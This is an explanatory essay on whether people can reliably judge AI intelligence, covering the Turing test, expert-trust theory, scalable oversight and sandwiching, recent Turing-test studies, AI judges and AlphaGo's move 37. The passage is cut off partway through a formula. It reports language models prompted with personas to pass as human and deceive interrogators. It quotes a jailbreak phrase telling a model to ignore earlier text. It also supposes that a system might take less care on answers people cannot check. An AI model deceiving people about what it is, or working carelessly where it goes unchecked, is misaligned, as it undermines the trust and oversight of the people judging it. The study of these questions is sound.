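# Whether humans are still the best judges of intelligence, and what this means for overseeing AI

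## What it means for people to judge a machine's intelligence

Judging a machine's intelligence means deciding how well it thinks or how good its work is, and people have done this since the first computers. They define what counts as intelligent, write the tests, supply the scores a program has to beat, and rate the answers it learns from. For most of that time, they also knew more than the machine about nearly everything on the test. As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The methods for making such systems follow their makers' intentions, and for detecting when they don't follow those intentions, are still imperfect.

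So the judges' reliability matters a good deal. A "judge" here is whoever or whatever decides how good an answer, move, proof or whole system is. The judge is usually a person, but can also be another AI model or an ordinary computer program.

### Turing's interrogator

The best-known proposal for having an ordinary person judge a machine's intelligence is the imitation game, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman, both out of sight, and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing offered this test as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss.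 He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications*, takes the word "average" in that prediction to exclude experts on AI. She also points out that the game records the interrogator's reaction and only indirectly the machine's behaviour. Turing therefore had to assume that the interrogator's everyday grasp of intelligence, picked up from living among other people, is sound. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, objects that Turing never argued that it is enough to convince an unspecified number of observers with unspecified qualifications.

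In IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, Proudfoot draws on a 1952 BBC radio discussion to present a defence of judging machines through ordinary interaction. Turing told listeners that he did not want to define thinking. People credit their neighbours with thought from ordinary dealings, without examining their brains under a microscope, and on Proudfoot's account Turing saw no reason to set a higher bar for computers. The critic in The New Atlantis replies that nobody judges their neighbours this way. On the critic's view, we assume on sight that any human being thinks, and we learn from conversation only how well that person does so.

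The critic seems to be right that the interrogator has little practice at judging from conversation alone whether the other party has a mind, since hardly anyone had to do this before computers could chat. That is a reason to doubt the interrogator's judgment. ELIZA, a simple chat program of the 1960s, could seem intelligent to ordinary people for long stretches. *The Turing Test*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that Turing's interrogator is better placed than ELIZA's users were, because the interrogator knows that one of the two players is a machine and tries to identify it over many trials.

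Proudfoot defends the ordinary judge more radically. Turing wrote in a 1948 report that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. Proudfoot takes this to mean that intelligence, for Turing, is a concept like colour. A computer is intelligent if it appears so to an average interrogator in a game where any topic is allowed, just as a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal light. A gullible interrogator can make a mistake, but the average one cannot be wrong in general, because the average reaction is part of what "intelligent" means. This may be what Turing meant, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a machine's proof is valid or its code is safe, since neither depends on how it appears to people.

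The imitation game also gives a machine no credit for being better than a person, and a machine that is better has to hide it. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 and after about thirty seconds gets the answer 105,621, which is 100 too low. Whether the error was a slip or a joke, it fits Turing's later remark in the same paper that "deadly accuracy" at arithmetic would give a machine away, so a well-programmed one would make mistakes on purpose. Turing also noted that a man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate, and that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do. He called this objection a very strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that passing is evidence of our kind of intelligence and that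 Turing never made it a requirement for every kind. That is a fair reply, but it means the game cannot show how far above people a machine stands.

### Setting the standard, measuring and checking

Judging a machine's intelligence covers at least three jobs. People set the standard by deciding what counts as good, measure how well a system meets that standard, and check whether a particular piece of work is right. Arguments about whether people are still good judges tend to shift between these jobs.

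*How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, by the engineer Chip Huyen, uses a bank's fraud-detection program to show how developers have normally tested AI. The bank sets the standard when it decides that a good program is one that agrees with its experienced analysts. It measures the program when it runs it on ten thousand old transactions that the analysts have labelled and counts the agreements. An analyst who phones a customer to ask about one suspicious transfer is checking. The analysts' labels are only as reliable as their judgment, but if the bank knows for certain which of the old transactions were fraudulent, it has what researchers call ground truth, meaning the correct answer, known independently of the judge being tested.

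A judge can fail at one of these jobs and do well at another. Somebody who barely knows the rules of chess can find the stronger of two programs by letting them play a hundred games and counting the wins, but could not tell whether Black's nineteenth move was any good. Huyen also notes that the result of a game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move. Conversely, a teacher can mark every sum correctly on an exam that is a poor test of mathematics. People also skip checks that they could easily do. The critic in The New Atlantis reprints Turing's addition and dismisses it as useless for telling man from machine because neither would have any trouble with it, but does not mention in discussing the sum that the answer is wrong.

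Counting wins is the idea behind the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½. For a player with a lead of *d* points,

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With no lead, the expected score is 0.5. A lead of 200 points raises it to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 to 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which means 91 points from a hundred games. After each game the ratings move in proportion to the gap between the actual and expected scores, so an upset shifts them more than a routine win does. Nobody has to understand the moves to calculate the ratings. But the ratings are purely relative. They predict who will beat whom, and would work in a pool of terrible players too. The same arithmetic works on votes, and public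 leaderboards rank chatbots by which of two answers people prefer, so those rankings depend on human judgment again.

### Whether a weaker judge can recognise a stronger mind

According to an old argument, only an equal or a superior can recognise intelligence. The reasoning is that a judge must know what makes an answer good to say that it is good, and anyone who knew that could have produced the answer. If so, people looking at a mind far above their own could not tell its best work from impressive nonsense. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates raises a closely related worry when he asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from somebody who merely claims to be one. Huyen compares today's developers to a student who has to mark the teacher's solution. Most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's arithmetic, but very few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics.

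The weak step is the middle one, that whoever can recognise an answer could have produced it. This is false for many problems. AI researchers call the difference in difficulty between producing a solution and checking one the generation-verification gap. One example is finding two whole numbers, both larger than 1, that multiply to 8,051. Someone who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) will fail twenty-two times before reaching 83, which divides it exactly. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, since 83 × 97 is 8,300 minus 249, or 8,051. A child who would have given up long before 83 can do this in a minute, without knowing who found the answer or how, and without trusting them.

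(A reader with a good eye might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives 90 − 7 and 90 + 7 straight away. That shortcut is quick only because the two factors lie close together. Still, it shows that the size of the gap depends on which methods the solver knows as well as on the problem.)

Software can be tested in a similar way. In Huyen's example, a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and anyone can run it on 15 and 20 to see whether it returns 5. Any other result means the function is wrong, but a correct result shows only that it works for that pair, so whoever chooses the tests has to think of the cases where it might fail.

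The argument that only an equal can judge does not hold in general, but it still applies to work that is hard to check, and much work is. Sometimes the standard is clear but checking takes a lot of effort. Gibberish is easy to reject as a summary of a book, but a coherent summary may be false in ways that only a reader of the book would notice, and the summary was meant to save people from reading it. For other tasks, such as writing a good essay, there is no agreed standard to check against. Huyen cites an experiment on chatbot answers in which people agreed with one another 81 per cent of the time, while GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, agreed with people 85 per cent of the time. This does not show that the model judges better than people do, because the figures measure only agreement, and a model that had learned people's shared mistakes would also score well.

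### A novice between two experts

Long before AI, people had to rely on work they could not check, and philosophers have studied how to do so sensibly. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman asks how a novice with no opinion on the subject worth relying on can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and ratings from third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records.

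Arguments help less than one would hope, because their premises usually lie inside the specialism. A novice can still notice that one expert has a reply to every objection while the other leaves objections standing, and Goldman counts this as a real, if inconclusive, sign of superior knowledge. Speed and polish are much poorer signs, since a well-coached witness has both. (So does any modern language model, whether or not it is right.)

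The agreement of other experts looks sturdier, and here Goldman has a small piece of mathematics. Let H be the disputed claim, and suppose that expert X believes it. If a second expert, Y, turns out to believe it too, the novice's odds on H should change by the factor

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false).

Suppose the novice starts at even odds, and each expert is four times as likely to believe H if it is true as if it is false. X's opinion alone raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If Y reached the same view independently, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 per cent. But if Y repeats whatever X says, Y would agree with X whether or not H is true, so the probability stays at 80 per cent, even with a thousand more such followers. The same reasoning applies to a panel of AI judges that learned from much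 the same data. Their unanimous verdict may be little stronger as evidence than a single judge's vote.

Bias is often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies paid for.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, though a novice who doesn't know the subject would seem unable to mark an expert's past answers. His solution is that a novice who can't check a statement now may be able to check it later. In the year 2000, only a specialist could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check by looking up. Similarly, a customer who could never have repaired an air conditioner can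 tell that it now runs. This is the generation-verification gap again, except that the novice has to wait to verify the answer. Checking answers this way lets novices establish that somebody is an expert without becoming experts themselves.

A track record does not always help people decide whom to trust. A juror cannot compile the past records of two expert witnesses, for example, and Goldman calls the overall result "decidedly mixed". An AI system's record covers only questions whose answers became known, so it supports trust on other questions only if the system takes the same care over both. A system that could tell which of its answers people were able to check might not take the same care over the rest.

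### Supervising a system that knows more

People who judge AI systems also shape them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model towards answers that people rate highly. If a rater prefers a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the rating misrepresents the model's quality and also pushes the model towards similar mistakes.

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people, or weaker models, supervise systems that are better than they are at the task. If the supervisors cannot tell good work from bad unaided, it is unclear how the inventor of such a method could know whether it helped them.

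Sandwiching is an experimental design that gets around this. Researchers pick a task on which the model knows more than one group of people and less than another, such as medical questions for a model that knows more than most of the public but less than specialists. The non-experts supervise the model with whatever help the method being tested gives them. The experts take no part until the end, when they mark the result, and their marks serve as the ground truth.

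The design needs experts who know more than the model, and as models improve, fewer subjects have such experts. Researchers then have to find tasks whose answers a computer can check, or put the judge at a disadvantage, for instance by asking questions about a story that only the model has read.

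## How well people judge human intelligence and tell it from a machine's

People have had far more practice at judging one another than at judging machines. To test how well they judge intelligence, psychologists ask someone to guess how intelligent a person is and compare the guess with that person's score on a standardised intelligence test, which they treat as the correct answer.

### Rating one's own intelligence

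People's ratings of their own intelligence are only modestly related to their test scores, even though people have seen more evidence of their own intelligence than anyone else has. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), combines 278 results from 115 separate groups of adults, 36,833 people in all. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.30.

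A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 if they move exactly in step, 0 if the one gives no guide to the other, and −1 if one falls as the other rises. Psychologists call 0.30 "moderate", which sounds better than it is. Take two people at random. If ratings and scores both follow the usual bell curve, the chance that the person with the higher opinion of their own intelligence also has the higher score is

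½ + arcsin(*r*) / π,

with the arcsine in radians. For *r* = 0.30 this comes to 0.5 + 0.305/3.142, or about 60 per cent. A coin would get 50. Being right three times in four would take a correlation of about 0.71.

People rated their numerical ability more accurately than their verbal, spatial or general ability, and students rated themselves more accurately than the general public did. Having just taken the test made no clear difference to people's accuracy.

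Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022), in *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, had 281 people, most of them university students, estimate their own IQ in several areas before taking tests. Agreement between the estimates and the test results was 0.40 for numbers and only 0.10 for words, where 1 is perfect. The reason for the difference is unclear, but people may find out about their mistakes in arithmetic more often than about gaps in their vocabulary.

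The average participant claimed an IQ of 109, compared with a population average of 100, but this highly educated group did score above average. High self-ratings are less justified among the general public. Hofer and colleagues cite two large surveys in which 65 per cent of Americans thought they were more intelligent than average.

Many people have also heard that the least able are the most deluded about their ability. This is the Dunning–Kruger effect, after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger, who proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice it. If that held for intelligence, weak judges would be in real trouble, because they would not know when to ask for help. The usual evidence is that the lowest-scoring quarter of a group overestimates itself the most, but that pattern can appear when there is no such effect. Suppose that test scores average 100,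 that self-estimates average 109 with the same spread, and that the two correlate at 0.3. The best prediction of anyone's self-estimate is then

109 + 0.3 × (test score − 100).

People who score 80 will on average claim 103, 23 points too many, and people who score 120 will claim 115, 5 too few. The same formula gives both averages, and neither group is especially blind to its own ability. Hofer and colleagues therefore added two checks that this arithmetic does not distort. They tested whether self-estimates vary more among low scorers, and whether they rise more steeply with test scores among high scorers. The usual method had shown a Dunning–Kruger effect in general, verbal and spatial intelligence, but with the added checks only the verbal effect had any support.

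### Rating a stranger from a minute of video

*Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Christoph Heine and colleagues tested how well people judge strangers' intelligence. The 198 judges, 72 per cent of them university students, watched fifty one-minute videos of people doing things such as reading a weather report aloud, explaining the word "symmetry" or describing something they had recently enjoyed. After each video, the judges rated the person's intelligence on a five-point scale. The people in the videos had already taken three tests of cognitive ability, and the judges took the same three. Heine's team measured each judge's accuracy by how closely their ratings tracked the test scores of the people in the videos.

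Judges were more accurate if they were more intelligent, better at reading emotions, or more satisfied with their lives. The good judges relied on how clearly a person spoke, and on the vocabulary and content of what they said. Women and people with more empathy, openness or social curiosity were not more accurate, though Heine's team had expected them to be.

These effects are small. RiotIQ's *The good judge of intelligence*, a discussion on the forum of an online IQ test, reports correlations no larger than 0.23 in size, including one of about 0.21 between a judge's own intelligence and accuracy. By the formula above, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen judges will be the more accurate about 57 per cent of the time. The true relationship is probably a bit stronger, since a rating out of five after one minute is a crude measurement. The data support the claim that being intelligent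 helps somewhat. This is much weaker than the forum post's conclusion that "it takes one to know one", the old argument that only an equal can recognise intelligence. All the people in the videos were also within the ordinary human range of intelligence, so the experiment doesn't show how well anyone would judge a mind far above it.

One objection to this research is that human judges also made the intelligence tests. When Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon tried out the first modern test in Paris in 1905, they relied partly on teachers' opinions of which children were average. Psychologists still decide which abilities count. For example, some studies ask people to rate their "naturalistic intelligence", an ability from a contested theory. According to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, there is no standardised test for this ability. A test and a judge can also have the same bias. If both give credit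 for a large vocabulary, they will agree whether or not vocabulary is a good sign of intelligence.

The objection is right about setting the standard, because no correlation with a test can show that the test measures the right things to value. It is weaker as an objection to the measurement itself, because everyone who takes a test faces the same questions, most of which have right and wrong answers, and nobody loses marks for mumbling. So these experiments do show how well a quick impression matches a slow and careful procedure, even though people designed it.

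### Telling a person from a machine

The Turing test avoids this difficulty, since the experimenters know which witness is the machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Everyone played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. That came to 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

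The machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a chat program from the 1960s. The three language models had instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa also had the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, uses slang, mostly answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world.

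The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator mistook the machine for the human. An interrogator who guessed at random would do so 50% of the time.

| Machine | All games | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa without persona | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 28% | 42% |
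| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 17% | 25% |

The ELIZA result rules out the possibility that the interrogators weren't trying, because they could usually spot a weak machine. More time did not help them spot the strong ones. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games in which everyone had to talk for the full fifteen minutes, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had by then withdrawn. Interrogators took GPT-5 for the human in 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

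Interrogators took GPT-4.5 with its persona for the human 73 per cent of the time, so they were right only 27 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell the witnesses apart, they would have been right half the time. They therefore noticed a difference between the person and the machine but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

People also have trouble recognising other people as human. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* describes an earlier experiment in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time and said whether it was human. They judged real people to be human only 67 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time.

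### What the interrogators went by

In 61 per cent of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day or job, and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Only 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the sort that Turing had imagined. When interrogators explained their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase, and then how smoothly the conversation went, though some cited only a feeling.

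Interrogators were most accurate when they used less popular methods, such as typing something bizarre or trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, for example by telling it to ignore all earlier text. Asking about the weather or about human experiences worked worst. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because models have been trained on a vast amount of text about experiences like being in love or feeling the wind on one's face. They also caution that the bizarre messages may not have caused the higher accuracy, since the people who thought of sending them may have been better interrogators anyway.

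Knowing about language models did not measurably help judges, and neither did using chatbots often. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific workers, perhaps because they could ask a fellow student about campus slang or where to get lunch. But most of the undergraduates still picked GPT-4.5 with its persona over the student as the human.

Many of the interrogators who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it did not behave like the AI they knew. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". By 2025, people expected a machine to be polite and well informed, so a program that was neither could pass for a person. ELIZA may also have fooled some people who read too much into a simple program.

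Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a human and how badly it fits the interrogator's idea of an AI. This explains how a machine can seem human more often than real people do. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence. In the table, giving GPT-4.5 the persona of a bored teenager doubles its success, though it doesn't make the model more intelligent. Interrogators' verdicts were among the most accurate when they picked a witness as human for not knowing something. Ranking these systems by intelligence from the results would also put GPT-4o level with a program from the 1960s.

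Jones and Bergen reject the objection that the persona is a trick and the models did not really pass. They argue that every program needs instructions of some kind, which is fair. They also argue that a machine can fail for superficial reasons but cannot win on superficial tricks alone, because each game compares it directly with a person. This seems too strong. If the interrogator decides by style, a machine can win on style, provided it can also sustain a conversation, which ELIZA could not do. The persona's success shows how little the interrogators' usual evidence had to do with thinking.

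However, giving the models the goal of seeming human was not enough. The researchers also had to tell them how to do it, through the persona.

### A test in Finnish

That limit may no longer hold. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) reports a Turing test run in Finnish in May 2026 with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a credible imitator. The model proposed a Finnish student or working adult who writes casually, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers used this prompt and added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer.

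The researchers registered in advance their prediction that the model would fail. Models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. The judges also had plenty of time, with games lasting between 30 and 100 minutes, and each judge had to ask at least three questions. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided.

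Segersven and Henttonen scored the judges by subtracting wrong verdicts from right ones and dividing by the total, so 0 means chance and 1 means every verdict was right. The judges scored 1/36, or about 0.03. With only 36 games, the margin of error is roughly a third of a point either way, and judges who were right about two times in three could easily have produced the same result. The experiment therefore shows that Finns are not reliably good at spotting the model, but it does not rule out some ability.

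The judges' reasons are more informative than the total. Judges cited colloquial language as a reason for their verdict in 23 exchanges, always as a sign of a human. Only 2 of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and 6 undecided. In one exchange, a judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their ten-year-old selves. One answer used a casual form of the Finnish verb for "go" and left out a comma. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at eighteen. The judge took the casual answer for the human's, but it was the machine's.

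In earlier imitation games, where people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, judging by language was consistently the most accurate strategy, because outsiders get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. The Finnish judges used this method, which is sound for catching human impostors, but it failed because the model's weaknesses differed from a human outsider's. Questions that drew on what the judges knew about language models worked better, leading to more right verdicts than wrong ones, but the judges used them in only about one exchange in seven.

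### Machines as the judges

If people are poor at these judgments, perhaps machines should make them. AI models already judge written work such as essays and research proposals, but it is often unclear whose verdict is right. Telling people from machines is a clearer test of a judge because the correct answer is always known.

Stuart Watt proposed such a test in 1996 and called it the inverted Turing test. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) explains that Watt was interested in naive psychology, people's natural tendency to recognise minds like their own. Under Watt's rule, a machine passes if it succeeds at telling humans from machines where human observers succeed, and fails where they fail. Even a machine that is much better than people at the task doesn't pass, because it evidently isn't judging the way they do.

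In a 2024 study by Rathi and colleagues, people were better than GPT-4 at telling humans from AI. GPT-4 read 500 transcripts of Turing tests, half of them with human witnesses, and had to say whether each witness was a person or an AI. It was right 36 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. It judged real people to be human in 35 per cent of cases and the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 71 per cent. The live interrogators in the same games had been right 65 per cent of the time, while 109 students who read the transcripts and could not ask questions were right 49 per cent of the time. The students and the interrogators came from different populations, which may account for part of the gap, but being able to choose the next question probably helps.

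By 2026, some AI systems were better than people at telling humans from machines in conversation. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. In each pair, one witness was a person and the other was a machine, and the judge had to say which was which. Human judges were right in 54.6 per cent of the pairs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 75.9 per cent. The best judge was GPTZero, a commercial program for detecting AI-written text, which was right in 89.4 per cent. Smaller and older models did no better than chance, and GPT-3.5 was right in only 40 per cent.

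The human figure appears to come from the original interrogators, who had to keep up two live chats under a time limit but could ask whatever they liked. The models could not choose the questions, but they could read two finished conversations side by side.

The total also hides two very different results, because almost half of the machine witnesses had the teenage persona.

| Judge | Witness without persona | Witness with persona |
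|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Human judges | 68.5% | 39.9% |

Opus 4.6 was nearly perfect at telling a machine from a human when the machine had no persona to play. When the machine had a page of instructions about slang and full stops, Opus 4.6's accuracy fell most of the way to chance, and people's fell well below chance. The models were at least 17 points more accurate than people both with and without the persona, but the persona made them less accurate too. GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed.

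### Whether the comparison is fair

These scores are not a reliable ranking of who understands people best, partly because the judges that did well came out after the machines they judged. Hager and colleagues point out that the newer models may have been trained on the older ones' writing, which would make it easier to recognise. Jones and Bergen also put their full transcripts online, so a later model could have been trained on some of the actual conversations. Nobody has shown that this happened. Hager and colleagues recommend a fair test, which would use machines as new as the judges.

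The choice of AI systems also put the human judges at a disadvantage. Before the main experiment, Jones and Bergen tested five prompts and seven models, and kept the combinations that were best at passing as human to people. They did not select for the ability to evade GPTZero. If researchers searched for a prompt that made the AI's text hard for GPTZero to detect, GPTZero's score might fall a long way too.

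Hager and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, on some of the benchmark's labelled conversations and tested it on the rest. It scored 78.5 per cent, slightly more than Opus 4.6, though it had the advantage of training on the same kind of material, which Opus 4.6 was not supposed to have had. DistilBERT is unlikely to have much insight into people, so the transcripts must contain regularities that a judge can exploit without any.

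GPTZero is an even clearer case. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. A detector can measure that predictability without following the conversation. Using this principle doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. DetectGPT, an open-source program that works in a similar way, scored 46 per cent. The method is also less effective on ELIZA, which is not a language model. ELIZA picks its replies by simple rules, so its text lacks the usual statistical traces. GPTZero identified it only 59 per cent of the time, while Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 did so every time. Hager and colleagues call GPTZero more of a detector of language models than of AI.

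A detector program with no concept of a mind got the best score on Watt's test, which is a serious problem for the test as a measure of naive psychology. It matters much less to someone who only wants to know whether a stranger online is a bot. For that purpose, the detector is the better choice, at least until the bots change.

### Speech

The machines' advantage in text did not carry over to speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine systems that listen and reply in speech. They mixed these recordings with conversations between people and with scripts read by a speech synthesiser. By September 2025, 397 people playing an online game had made 2,968 judgments about whether one of the speakers was human. None of the systems passed. Players took them for human between 7 and 31 per cent of the time, against 87 per cent for real people in English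 and 70 per cent in Chinese.

Here people judged better than the machines did, and were right 73 per cent of the time. Nine AI models that can process audio averaged 45 per cent, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 63 per cent. Several models were strongly biased towards one answer. GPT-4o's audio version recognised 96 per cent of the human conversations, but only because it called nearly everything human, including all but one of the 144 synthesised conversations.

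The human score is less impressive than it looks, however, because 288 of the 430 conversations in the test had a machine voice in them. A judge who always answered "machine" would have scored 67 per cent. People scored six points higher than that, and all nine AI models scored lower. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, well behind those that did best on the text transcripts. The study establishes that a model can speak fluently and still be poor at telling whether a speaker is human or a machine.

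Speech gave people more cues than a text chat would. Li and colleagues had raters score the conversations on 18 traits, and found that the systems came close to people in logic and memory. The systems were recognisable by their mechanical rhythm, flat emotion, lack of "um"s and breaths, and habit of agreeing too warmly with everything. Experience with AI had not helped players in Jones and Bergen's games, but it did in this study, where those most familiar with AI were right 79 per cent of the time and those least familiar 64 per cent.

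Li and colleagues used those ratings to build a better judge. They trained an audio model to predict how human raters would score a conversation on each of the 18 traits, then combined the predictions in a simple weighted sum. This judge was right 96 per cent of the time, and 93 per cent on the synthesised conversations, a kind absent from its training data. It also did well on recordings from three outside collections, though none of those contained a new conversational system. Because the judge learned from people's ratings, people could evidently hear the relevant differences, but they were much worse at using them to tell human from machine.

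## Go and chess: judging play stronger than one's own

The judges in those experiments could all do what the machines were imitating, which was to talk like a person. Board games were the first field in which people had to judge something they could not do themselves. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in 1997, and chess programs have since become far stronger than the best human players. The best human players stayed ahead in Go, a game of surrounding territory and capturing stones, until March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one.

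### Move 37

In the second game, AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board and played move 37 in a different area, just beneath a single white stone. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes a Wired report that the commentators could not begin to assess the move. "It's not a human move," said Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo five months earlier and then advised its makers. Fan did not understand the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it fitted AlphaGo's other moves.

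According to Google, the chance of a human playing move 37 was 1 in 10,000. This number measures how unusual the move was, and many terrible moves would be just as unlikely. Google gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

AlphaGo also estimated its own chance of winning as it played. According to American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said that the program had rated its chances as high from the middle of the second game, when professional commentators still couldn't tell who was ahead. Strong players disagreed about the game even after it was over. Lee said he had never felt he was leading, while An Younggil, another professional, thought the lead had changed hands several times.

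KataGo, a Go program released in 2019, also supports AlphaGo's move 37. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have played the same move after one other exchange. This is some evidence that the move was good, but weaker evidence than an unrelated expert's opinion, because both programs learned largely by playing against themselves and could have picked up the same mistaken ideas.

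### What the result settled

Nobody had to understand move 37 to find out which side was stronger. The rules of Go define a win, so the result of a game is ground truth that requires no expert. (All five games in fact ended when one side resigned, but a player has no reason to give up a game that could still be won.)

The result also showed that the experts had misjudged AlphaGo. They could study its five games against Fan, and some had found mistakes in its play. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* reported that two specialists in computer games, Jonathan Schaeffer and David Fotland, still expected Lee to win. Lee had predicted that he would win by a landslide. He lost the first three games, and Fortune (2016) reported that by the time he won the fourth, he had admitted to underestimating the program.

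Five games are not many, though. If the two sides had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had about a 19 per cent chance (6/32) of winning at least four. Stronger evidence came around New Year 2017, when an improved version won all 60 fast games it played online against various opponents. Even a player with a 90 per cent chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about twice in a thousand attempts.

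The results measured AlphaGo's strength but not the quality of move 37, since AlphaGo might have won the second game in spite of that move. Testing the move by results alone would require many games from that position, some with the move and some without it, between players strong enough to make use of it. Only programs are strong enough, so people would again have to decide whether to trust them.

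Commentators had trouble judging AlphaGo's moves partly because they used the wrong standard. In Go, a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, and AlphaGo chose the moves most likely to win, whatever the margin. It would choose a 99 per cent chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80 per cent chance of winning by twenty. Late in the second game, commentators called one of its moves a blatant mistake because it gave up points. An suggested that such moves were better understood as a declaration of victory.

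Professionals soon began to learn from the program. "No move is impossible to play anymore," said the world champion Zhou Ruiyang, in comments that DeepMind (2017) published. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on games the program played against itself, Fan assures readers that one strange early move is not a misprint. Professionals could copy the program's moves without knowing when they were right.

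### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tested whether the best human players could learn the ideas behind a program's moves. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, taught itself chess without seeing a human game. Yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many familiar human concepts inside its neural network. Schut's team looked for concepts that people did not have.

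The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, enough for the stronger to score about 61 per cent against the weaker, so the differences pointed to things AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, the researchers compared AlphaZero's chosen line of play with lines it rated lower.

A neural network represents a position as a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers looked for a second list, *v*, to use as weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the products gives the position a score, written *v·z*. They required the score to be higher along the preferred line than along the worse one,

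*v·z*(preferred) > *v·z*(worse), at each step,

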